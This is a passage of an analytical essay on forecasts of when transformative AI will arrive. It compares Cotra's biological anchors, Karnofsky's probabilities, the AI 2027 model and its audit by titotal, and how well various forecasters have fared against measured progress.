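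The full report uses more specific scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. As the law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises them, the four scenarios range from a stall, with AI still unreliable, to AI that matches or surpasses people at the cognitive work in remote jobs. People could check in 2030 whether that last scenario had happened. But all four are again described as "plausible", which doesn't help a government that can prepare properly for only two of them decide which two to choose.

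### Karnofsky's numbers

A forecast can include numbers and still be imprecise. In September 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The first figure is a minimum, so he could have meant 11% or 30%. The last leaves a chance of about one third that it arrives after 2100 or never, but doesn't separate those two outcomes.

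Three of the sources behind this view gave their own numerical forecasts: the 2016 survey of AI researchers, Cotra's biological anchors, and Davidson's *semi-informative priors*, which ignore nearly everything specific about how AI works. Davidson estimated the yearly chance of success from how often comparable ambitious research goals have been reached, then lowered it because researchers had been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without success.

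In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, two participants in a challenge to criticise influential arguments tried to work out how he had got from these sources to his forecast:

| Probability of arrival | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | 25% | 49% | 69% |
| Biological anchors | 18% | Over 50% | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| Karnofsky | Over 10% | About 50% | About 67% |

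(The figures for the sources are the critics' readings, except for the 13%, which is Karnofsky's.)

The critics fitted curves to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100, and combined the curves in several ways. The separate and combined curves gave probabilities of 8% to 25% by 2036, 11% to 42% by 2060 and 18% to 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's forecast fits the ranges for 2036 and 2100, but his 50% by 2060 is higher than on any of the curves. The critics still thought it reasonable, because their curves are less accurate between 2036 and 2100, and the survey and the biological anchors both give a probability of around 50% or more by 2060.

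This test was easy to pass because the ranges include each source's own forecast, so almost any weighted average of the three would have fallen inside them for 2036 and 2100. Karnofsky never stated his weights, and the critics couldn't recover them because very different weights give similar results. The survey alone comes close to his forecast, and so does a mixture with 80% on the biological anchors and 20% on Davidson's priors, which gives about 16%, 45% and 68%. Elsewhere Karnofsky wrote that his best guesses were similar to those of the biological anchors, which favours the mixture. But he had also listed six other detailed pieces of research that gave no dates, and nobody can calculate how those affected his forecast.

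The critics asked him to explain how he had weighed his sources and to define the event better. He had described transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", with a focus on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The second description is much easier to test. His three sources also forecast slightly different things. Cotra defined her milestone by economic growth, and Davidson defined his as a program that could do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person.

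### The case for words

People who prefer words to numbers often worry about false precision. Friedman and colleagues quote a leading intelligence textbook whose author asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from "greater conviction", since both rest on gut feeling. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided exact numbers because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". The tournament results answer this worry well for questions about the next few months, where rounding off such differences made forecasts less accurate. The worry is more reasonable for AI, where dates are years away and hardly any forecasts have come due.

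Words also help groups to agree. Budescu and colleagues say the climate panel chose verbal terms partly because its scientists' probabilities can differ so much that no single number would represent them all. The same difficulty probably arises for an AI report with advisers from more than 30 countries. But Kent's board also agreed on its wording, and that agreement hid a difference of opinion its readers would have wanted to know about.

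Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for plausible scenarios without first agreeing on the odds. They point out that an official can't learn from a forecast of a 20% chance whether any particular policy would change that chance. They think it would be more useful to forecast how the date changes under different policies, and to decide in advance which events should make planners reconsider their plans. One of their examples is AI that can finish, without help, software projects that last several weeks.

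Planners who use scenarios still rely on probabilities when they choose which scenarios to consider. They have to exclude some as implausible, or the list would never end, and when they disagree about which to exclude, they are disagreeing about probabilities. A forecast of what would happen under a particular policy also needs a probability, for the same reasons as any other forecast.

A range of numbers can express most of the doubt that people want to convey with words. Budescu and colleagues recommend printing a range beside each phrase and making it wider when the evidence is weaker, so that one event might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". Their experiment suggests that readers notice the difference, since people who saw the narrower ranges typically gave a range of 11 percentage points for "very likely", while those who saw the wider ones gave 23. Google DeepMind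 could have written, for example, "plausible (10% to 50%)". That would have supported its choice of safety measures just as well, and readers would have known whether Google DeepMind disagreed with a forecaster who said 5% or 80%.

The choice of words can also affect how readers judge a forecast and the people who made it. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), a news report on a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain, describes how some of the UN climate panel's terms made readers think that scientists were "divided" or that their predictions were "extreme or implausible".

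Giving a range doesn't make a vague event clearer, though. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define the event as exactly as they can before giving it a probability, because readers who disagree about a sentence may have different events in mind rather than different odds. Even if Karnofsky had written 45% to 55% instead of "about 50%", people in 2060 might still disagree about whether their world was qualitatively different.

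## How have the forecasts fared so far?

Nobody can score forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive yet, because it hasn't arrived, and people may disagree about the date even when it does. But people can score the forecasts' inputs, such as how fast algorithms improve, and forecasts of smaller things that were due sooner, such as benchmark scores and company revenue.

### Cotra's three trends

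Cotra gave a number for each trend, so her report is unusually easy to check. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her numbers with newer data from Epoch AI. He takes the comparison from John Crox, who used those data in 2025 to update Davidson's model of AI speeding up its own development.

Cotra did well on spending and hardware prices. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train and used somewhat more than 10^26 FLOP. Both of Cotra's figures were too high by less than a factor of four, over a period when the largest runs grew more than 300-fold. The superforecasters whose inputs Hadshar tried in Cotra's model had expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million.

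Her forecast for algorithms was much worse. She assumed that they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Over five years, Epoch AI's rate gives a gain of about 240 times, compared with about four times at hers.

Cotra started from the image classifiers' rate, a factor of about 1.7 a year, and lowered it because she thought narrow benchmarks would exaggerate progress. Alexander reports that later research suggested they understate it. Algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching a 2012 image classifier is an easy task. Still, Cotra's adjustment accounted for the smaller part of the error, since even 1.7 is far below 3.0.

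The figure of 3.0 is uncertain. Some critics think Epoch AI's method confuses making existing models cheaper with making new, larger ones better. Because of this criticism, Crox used 1.5 in his most conservative scenario.

### How large was the error?

On Epoch AI's data, effective compute has grown by 10.7 times a year, with computing power contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms 3.0. (The figures don't multiply exactly because of rounding.)

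Alexander says Cotra and Davidson both assumed 3.6-fold annual growth, while Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original settings. Alexander's number looks like a mistake, because 3.6 is also the measured growth in computing power alone. Cotra's three trends after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, which matches Crox's figure for Davidson.

To see how much this matters, suppose that transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have:

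| Growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Years to close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | Cotra's trends after 2025, and Crox's figure for Davidson | 30 |
| 3.6 times | Alexander's figure for both | 22 |
| 10.7 times | Epoch AI's data | 12 |

Alexander's point still holds after the correction, and the error is larger. But the figure of 2.5 is for the years after 2025. Until then, Cotra expected the largest training runs to grow about fourfold a year, slightly faster than they did. So for the years we can check, nearly all of her error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. It is harder to tell whether she was also wrong to expect training runs to grow more slowly after 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had clearly done a larger training run than GPT-4.5's by early 2026, but companies disclose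 so little that the estimate is very uncertain.

Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to what people expect now. This is true only if the correction also changes her limit on total improvement. On the medium-horizon hypothesis, she allowed algorithms to improve by at most a factor of 1,000 by 2100. If they improved threefold each year, they would reach that limit by 2026. In the simplified version of her calculation, raising the rate but keeping the limit moves the medium-horizon date only from 2044 to about 2043. Removing the limit as well moves it to 2035, or to 2032 if the calculation also counts algorithmic gains between 2020 and 2025.

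### Crox's rerun

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. In fact Crox changed two things, and the growth rates account for only about half of the difference:

| Version of Davidson's model | AI can automate the whole economy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a lower compute requirement | 2032 |
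| With both | Late 2028 |
| With both, averaged over three scenarios | 2030 |

The scenarios in the last row range from 2026 to 2035. The middle one has growth slowing as training runs become too expensive.

Crox estimates that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, where Davidson had assumed 10^36. Crox got the lower figure by guessing that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then counting up from there using Davidson's assumption that automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to base on data and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

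Davidson took his requirement largely from Cotra, and Crox reached 2030 partly by replacing it with one about 5,000 times smaller. This makes the rerun a weaker defence of biological anchors.

### Have any of the anchors failed?

Epoch AI's growth rate also allows a rough test of the anchors themselves. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If effective compute grows by 10.7 times a year from there, it reaches the median of each hypothesis much sooner than with Cotra's inputs:

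| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Cotra's inputs | Measured growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2037 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2044 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2044 | 2031 |

By this estimate, developers passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2024 without producing transformative AI. That counts against the hypothesis, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon hypothesis can soon be tested in the same way.

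Alexander considers the short-horizon hypothesis already ruled out, because METR finds that AI systems can do tasks that take people hours, yet these systems aren't transformative. But METR measures how long tasks take people, whereas the hypothesis concerns how long a model waits for feedback in training, and Cotra had allowed that a model trained on short tasks might manage long ones. The hypothesis also can't be ruled out until AI systems have had the computing power it calls for.

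The last two dates assume that growth continues at the same pace until 2030 or later. Crox expected electricity to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 FLOP of actual computation, which training runs would reach in about 2030. If growth slows at that point, the medium-horizon hypothesis may go untested for some time.

### Cotra's own forecasts

Cotra has revised her forecast several times, always towards earlier dates. In 2020 her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She said the change came more from further thought and discussion than from events. She has since given a median of 2031 or 2032, although for a less demanding milestone than transformative AI.

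In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best AI system would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 24 hours. The record was then just under five hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought her software forecasts for the year were much too conservative.

A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Three or four moves in the same direction are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest Cotra has been adjusting too slowly.

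### Was it one bad input or a bad method?

Alexander thinks the record mostly vindicates Cotra's method. AI has improved largely because developers built bigger data centres and found more efficient algorithms, and no completely new approach has replaced deep learning. The main break he sees from this pattern since 2020 came in 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computation while working on an answer (*test-time compute*). He thinks this change was too small to explain the error.

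A rebuttal to Alexander argues that test-time compute was the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about. GPT-5's training run was only a little more than twice the size of GPT-4's, whereas the training run for each earlier generation of GPT had been about 100 times larger than the last. A forecaster looking only at training runs would have expected little from GPT-5. One reader replied that test-time compute brought about two years of progress almost for free, but that developers can't repeat this many times, because letting a model think for long enough eventually costs more than hiring a person.

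The rebuttal mainly criticizes the anchors. Multiplying five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives a result that is wrong by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. That only works if every guess has some connection to the answer. The critic thinks the computation done by nematodes has none, and isn't reassured that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Even if two implausible assumptions average out to a sensible number, including them makes the rest of the forecast hard to trust.

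Yudkowsky objects that the method gives its users too much freedom. Kokotajlo recalls that he changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to the values he believed and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and then looking for inputs to match. Kokotajlo agreed that this happens a lot, but said working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

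Kokotajlo's result is good evidence that the framework could yield an early date before early dates were popular. It is also good evidence for Yudkowsky's point, because no one could use the framework to decide whether Kokotajlo's inputs were better than Cotra's.

Transformative AI has not arrived yet, so neither side can check its forecast against an actual date. Alexander judges Cotra's 2050s date wrong and Crox's 2030 date about right by comparing them with the expectations of well-informed people in 2026, who could also be wrong. By that standard, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but he gave no date, and "earlier than 2050" is much easier to get right than a specific date. He also expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation obsolete, but so far most of the surprise has come from faster progress with existing methods.

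The record supports Cotra's choice to measure progress in effective compute, but not yet her use of the brain to estimate how much transformative AI would need.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* described the future month by month, so its authors can check how closely events have matched it. For each numerical prediction, they calculate a pace, where 1 means progress has been as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

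In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power and most of those were on track.

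By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from their decision to stop grading the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Both changes are reasonable for measuring the current pace, but they make it impossible to compare the two figures directly.

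The scenario also contains many predictions without numbers. It correctly predicted that coding would be the first research skill to become heavily automated, and was roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. It predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. It also predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

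Slower progress than the scenario assumes would push its dates back. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, which Lifland and colleagues give as mid-2027. At 60%, it would happen in early 2028.

This assumes that the rest of the scenario will be late by the same proportion. So far, only the part in which people still do most of the research can be checked against events. The later part depends on AI speeding up its own development, which could go much faster or slower than the authors imagined.

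Forecasters can quickly change their minds about how good their forecasts were. In August, Lifland thought he had been right to override his model in 2025. The model had given December 2028 for an AI that could replace the best programmers, while his own median was 2030. By November he and his co-authors expected a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027, and if that forecast is correct, the model's date was closer than his.

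### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

People who forecast by judgement have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd calls this a small error, but if the delay grows in proportion to the forecast, something a leader expects within two years could take as many as six.

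Two other exercises give more detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to come due from its 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Here are some of the results from all three:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
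| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI achieved it in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2025 | 40% (median of the 421) | 40.7% |
| The same, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion (median of the 421) | $30.4 billion |
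| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (researchers) | September 2026 |

Forecasters did not always expect too little change. The 421 forecasters were close on most benchmarks, and they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. They were also unusual in that half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

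Todd traces many of his errors to a change in the trend. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. In the 2022 tournament, too, a simple rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as the individual forecasters. That result isn't a test of AI forecasting alone, though, because the questions also covered weapons and climate technology, where many things barely changed.

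### From next year's benchmarks to transformative AI

Short-term accuracy has so far been a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts are right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Views on risk aren't the same as timelines, but Epoch AI found something similar for timelines. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as people who expected it later. Cotra came third out of the 421 forecasters, so she is clearly good at forecasting a year ahead, but her 2020 report was still wrong about algorithms.

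One reason is that forecasters can agree about how benchmark scores will change but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that transformative AI is decades away. He thinks benchmark scores are a poor measure of how close AI is to doing people's jobs, and he doesn't expect them to rise slowly. A rapid rise in scores is therefore only weak evidence against his forecast, while a lasting stall would be strong evidence against a forecast like Lifland's.

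Near-term results do matter when a late date depends on an input growing slowly. With the superforecasters' estimates, Cotra's model gave a median of around 2090, mainly because they expected spending on training to grow slowly. Spending has already far exceeded their expectations, so anyone who still favours a date that late needs a different reason.

A more direct test comes in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

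## Does being able to check a forecast's parts make it more credible?

Nobody will be able to score most long-range forecasts for years, so people have to judge them largely by how the forecaster arrived at them. A forecast has up to five parts that an outsider might want to check. It starts from *data*, such as chip prices. Its *structure* is the set of equations or rules that turn the data into a date, and its *parameter values* are the numbers that go into those equations. *Weights* set how much each hypothesis, method or person counts. Many forecasters finish with an *adjustment by judgement*.

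A forecast's *auditability* is the extent to which outsiders can inspect, change and test these parts. It varies a great deal between the kinds of forecast in the earlier sections:

| Part | Cotra's report | AI Futures Model | Researcher survey | Verbal statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Anyone can look up and update nearly all of it | METR's results are public, but outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's staff surveys | Anyone can download the anonymised answers | Only what the writer cites |
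| Structure | Anyone can rerun the spreadsheet | Anyone can run the model online | Anyone can refit the curves, but respondents' reasoning is hidden | Hidden |
| Parameter values | Open to change; evidence can test the trends, but hardly the horizon length | Open to change; evidence can test the doubling times, but not yet what an Automated Coder needs | Hidden | Hidden |
| Weights | Open to change, very hard to test | The forecaster's choice, though anyone can run each anchor alone | Anyone can reweight people or question formats | Hidden |
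| Final adjustment | Small and explained | Published with reasons, very hard to test | Hidden | Possibly the whole forecast |

Being able to change a number in a forecast is much less useful than being able to test it. Anyone can replace Cotra's 20% weight on the short-horizon hypothesis and see how the forecast date changes, but no measurement could show that 15% would have been right. Evidence can only support or weaken the hypothesis itself, as it has begun to do with the lifetime anchor.

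### The model behind AI 2027

The best example of an outsider checking an AI forecast concerns the model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) presented the model in *Timelines Forecast*, using two methods to estimate when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*. This is AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. That standard is somewhat more demanding than the one for an Automated Coder.

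**Extending time horizons.** With Lifland's central values, this method works as follows:

1. The best public AI system has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. A superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, on METR's tasks. That is 16.3 doublings away.
3. The next doubling takes 4.5 months. There is a 45% chance that later doublings take equally long, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more.
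4. Making the AI fast and cheap enough adds four months, and companies' unreleased systems are about one month ahead of public ones.
5. AI increasingly speeds up research along the way, which shortens the whole path.

Without the last step, the path takes about 76 months if the doubling time stays constant and 40 if it shortens. The full simulation drew most of its inputs from wide ranges and gave a median of August 2027.

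Lifland preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. It then adds time for everything that an AI with that score still couldn't do. The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column comes from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

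| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Median date from this method | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
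| All-things-considered median | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### titotal's audit

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model after going through the write-up and about 300 lines of code.

#### The equations

The write-up described the shortening doublings only in words, so titotal worked out the equation. Leaving out AI's help with research, the number of doublings after t months is

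n = ln(1 − t ÷ 45) ÷ ln 0.9

This curve becomes infinite at 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. If the best AI system of 2025 had managed only tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds, the curve would have reached a horizon of 15 minutes in 44 months and every longer horizon within the next month. When a Reddit user tried this starting value in the simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

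Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability that successive doublings get shorter, because the arguments for this are weaker for short tasks. That is reasonable, but the original code didn't make this adjustment. It also used exactly 10% in every run, although this was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

#### The code

The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best human score in 2026. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by judgement, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed his estimate, but he agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer. (titotal first accused the write-up of leaving these ranges out, then found them in a table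 and apologised.)

The most consequential error was in the speed-up from AI's help. When titotal ran the model backwards, it gave a research speed-up of about 0.6 in 2022, compared with 1.1 in 2025. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024, so research couldn't have accelerated that much. The code didn't do what Lifland and Jurkovic had intended, although titotal attributed the error to the equation.

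They had meant the speed-up minus 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The code instead made the whole speed-up grow exponentially, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway there, the two rules give

intended: 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.87

coded: 1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) = 3.06

The effect on the date is easy to estimate from Lifland's central values, if half of AI progress comes from algorithms and AI speeds up only that half:

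| | Steady doublings | Each 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help from AI | 76 months | 40 months |
| Speed-up as coded | 40 months (mid-2028) | 21 months (late 2026) |
| Speed-up as intended | 49 months (spring 2029) | 26 months (spring 2027) |

So the mistake makes the forecast date for the superhuman coder five to ten months earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that it shifts the full model's median by about nine months.

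#### The fit to past data

titotal also compared the model with METR's record of past AI systems. With the speed-ups included, the median curve with shortening doublings didn't match the record at all, and the one with steady doublings matched it only loosely.

A better fit wouldn't have shown that the forecast was right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points, and they matched about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

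### What the audit changed

Lifland and his co-authors replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They accepted that the model contained "a few outright errors", and said they hadn't checked how well it reproduced the past before publishing it. They paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic, whose suggestions had already led to a revision in May. With Lifland's inputs, the median from extending time horizons moved twice:

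| Version | Median for a superhuman coder |
| --- | --- |
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| After the May revision | February 2029 |
| After all the corrections | November 2029 |

The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and his co-authors call corrections of this size normal in a young field. That may be true, but readers of *AI 2027* had seen only the first version, and two outsiders moved its median by more than two years.

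Lifland and Jurkovic also withdrew one of their arguments that doublings are getting shorter. OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after its main training run, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. They had thought that correcting for this shrinking delay would make progress appear to accelerate more. But titotal showed that the correction makes it appear to accelerate less, because the shrinking delay had made recent progress look faster than it was.

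They still defend the general idea that doublings get shorter, and now think they should have given it more than 45%. One of their two main arguments is still that a capable enough AI would have an infinite horizon. But they doubted this argument in an April 2025 footnote, because METR measures whether an AI succeeds at a task, not whether it does better than a person.

Daniel Filan raised a related problem on the AXRP podcast. METR's times come only from people who finished the task. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do certain tasks, and that person takes an hour, while an AI succeeds at them 30% of the time. The AI is far better than most people at these tasks, but they still count as too hard for it because the threshold is a 50% success rate. Lifland agreed that this is unintuitive and prefers a definition that gives people as long as they need. His argument works better with that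 definition, but METR's published horizons don't use it.

### The case for giving credit

Anyone who thinks the model's date is too early can find which estimate makes it early. FutureSearch's date was later than Lifland's, and the table of gaps shows that their largest difference was over how long AI would take to work without feedback. FutureSearch expected progress to longer tasks to take less time than Lifland did, so that gap doesn't explain its later date. On feedback, FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. If AI agents do well mainly because they can keep checking, they may struggle with work that isn't scored automatically.

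In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained FutureSearch's disagreement for readers who hadn't read the full forecast. The two groups disagreed about something researchers could study, but researchers have much less to study in the 17-year gap between the two formats of the AI Impacts survey.

Cotra's report has the same advantage. Barnett, nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn could each object to a particular input or equation, and people could later identify her forecast of algorithmic progress as the main error because she had written the number down. When a survey respondent's forecast is wrong, people can't trace the error to a particular assumption in this way.

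But a model deserves this credit only when someone competent has checked it. *AI 2027*'s website had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, and the code was public throughout. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger recalls having already looked through the code and set the probability that doublings would get shorter to about zero, but missing many of the problems that titotal found. Published code that nobody has examined closely deserves only a little more trust than hidden code, because publishing it at least risks exposing its mistakes.

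### Judgement inside the model

Much of a checkable model can still be guesswork. Lifland said on AXRP that when he first set probabilities for the shape of the curve, he thought the doublings would probably get shorter. But he didn't know of much evidence for this and many people disagreed, so he gave steady and shortening doublings similar weight. In his newer model he gives shortening doublings about 90%.

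The weight on shortening doublings was twice as high after an audit that removed one argument for them and challenged the others. Lifland had thought more about the question in the meantime and may be right, but the audit didn't determine the weight.

He chose the newer model's rate of shortening more carefully. He estimated how much harder it is to go from one task length to another, without looking at what rate his estimates implied, and then found the rate that fit them best. He also gave a little weight to past data. Not seeing the implied rate while estimating makes it harder to choose a number because it gives the desired date, but it can't show that the intuitions are right.

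A model with enough adjustable parameters can also match almost any view its builder already holds. titotal counted at least nine parameters in the original model's first method and about five more in its second, with only eleven data points behind METR's trend. Lifland accepted that this was a reason for distrust, but said the modelling had changed his views and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028, largely because of it.

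### Do people spot errors better when they can see inside?

The detail can also give readers too much confidence. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared a graph of *AI 2027*'s predicted time horizons to show that new AI systems were on track. titotal found that the graph didn't come from the model. In the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and apologised. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

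An experiment on apartment prices suggests that people who can see how a model works may be worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. They varied whether people could see how the model calculated its price, and whether it used two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone had the same facts about each apartment and saw the same predicted price.

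Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's price for them was much too high. People who saw the simple model with its calculation visible were best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more inclined to follow them on ordinary apartments. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the calculation were less likely to correct the mistake.

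Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. The result held when they scaled the prices down to typical American levels. When they asked people for their own estimate before showing them the model, those who could see its calculation corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the calculation almost disappeared. The most likely explanation for the disadvantage is that the extra detail distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms.

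The experiments tested ordinary people making quick estimates, so they don't show that titotal would have done better without the code. They are more relevant to someone who spends ten minutes on a forecaster's website. That person should probably write down a date before opening the model, and the forecaster should put the model's weakest assumptions next to the headline result.

### When a forecaster overrides the model

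Lifland's preferred method gave December 2028, but his own median was 2030, mainly because he added time for mistakes and limitations he didn't know about. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

Nobody can score either date yet, but there is other evidence that he was right to distrust the model. After the May 2025 revision, the same method gave March 2030, and the code still contained the speed-up bug. His allowance for unknown mistakes was therefore about as large as the effect of the improvements he made a month later.

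But an outsider can't check an allowance for unknown mistakes in advance, because the same reason would support a shift of six months or six years. Someone who disliked a model's answer could use the allowance to move the date wherever they wanted. Lifland published both the model's date and his adjusted one, which is the best safeguard available. If he does this often enough, other people can work out whether his adjustments usually help.

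### Three anchors and one forecaster

In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizon "independently" gave him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He also noted that slowing *AI 2027*'s schedule to match the actual pace of progress gave a similar date.

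How much confidence this justifies depends on whether the anchors could go wrong separately. Suppose each gives a date with a standard error of 12 months, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. The standard error of their average is then

12 × √((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3)

If the errors are unrelated, this is about 7 months, a large improvement. If their correlation ρ is 0.8, it is about 11 months, and the second and third anchors add almost nothing.

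The errors are probably closely related, because all three anchors use the same forecast of effective compute and one person's inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Kokotajlo had also worked with models like this for years and had published a median of mid-2028 in April, so he would have had a fair idea of what a doubling time of four or five months implies without running the model.

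The other forecasters' results also suggest that the person choosing the inputs mattered more than the anchor. Kokotajlo's date hardly changed from one anchor to another, but the three forecasters' final medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, even though all three had the same anchors available.

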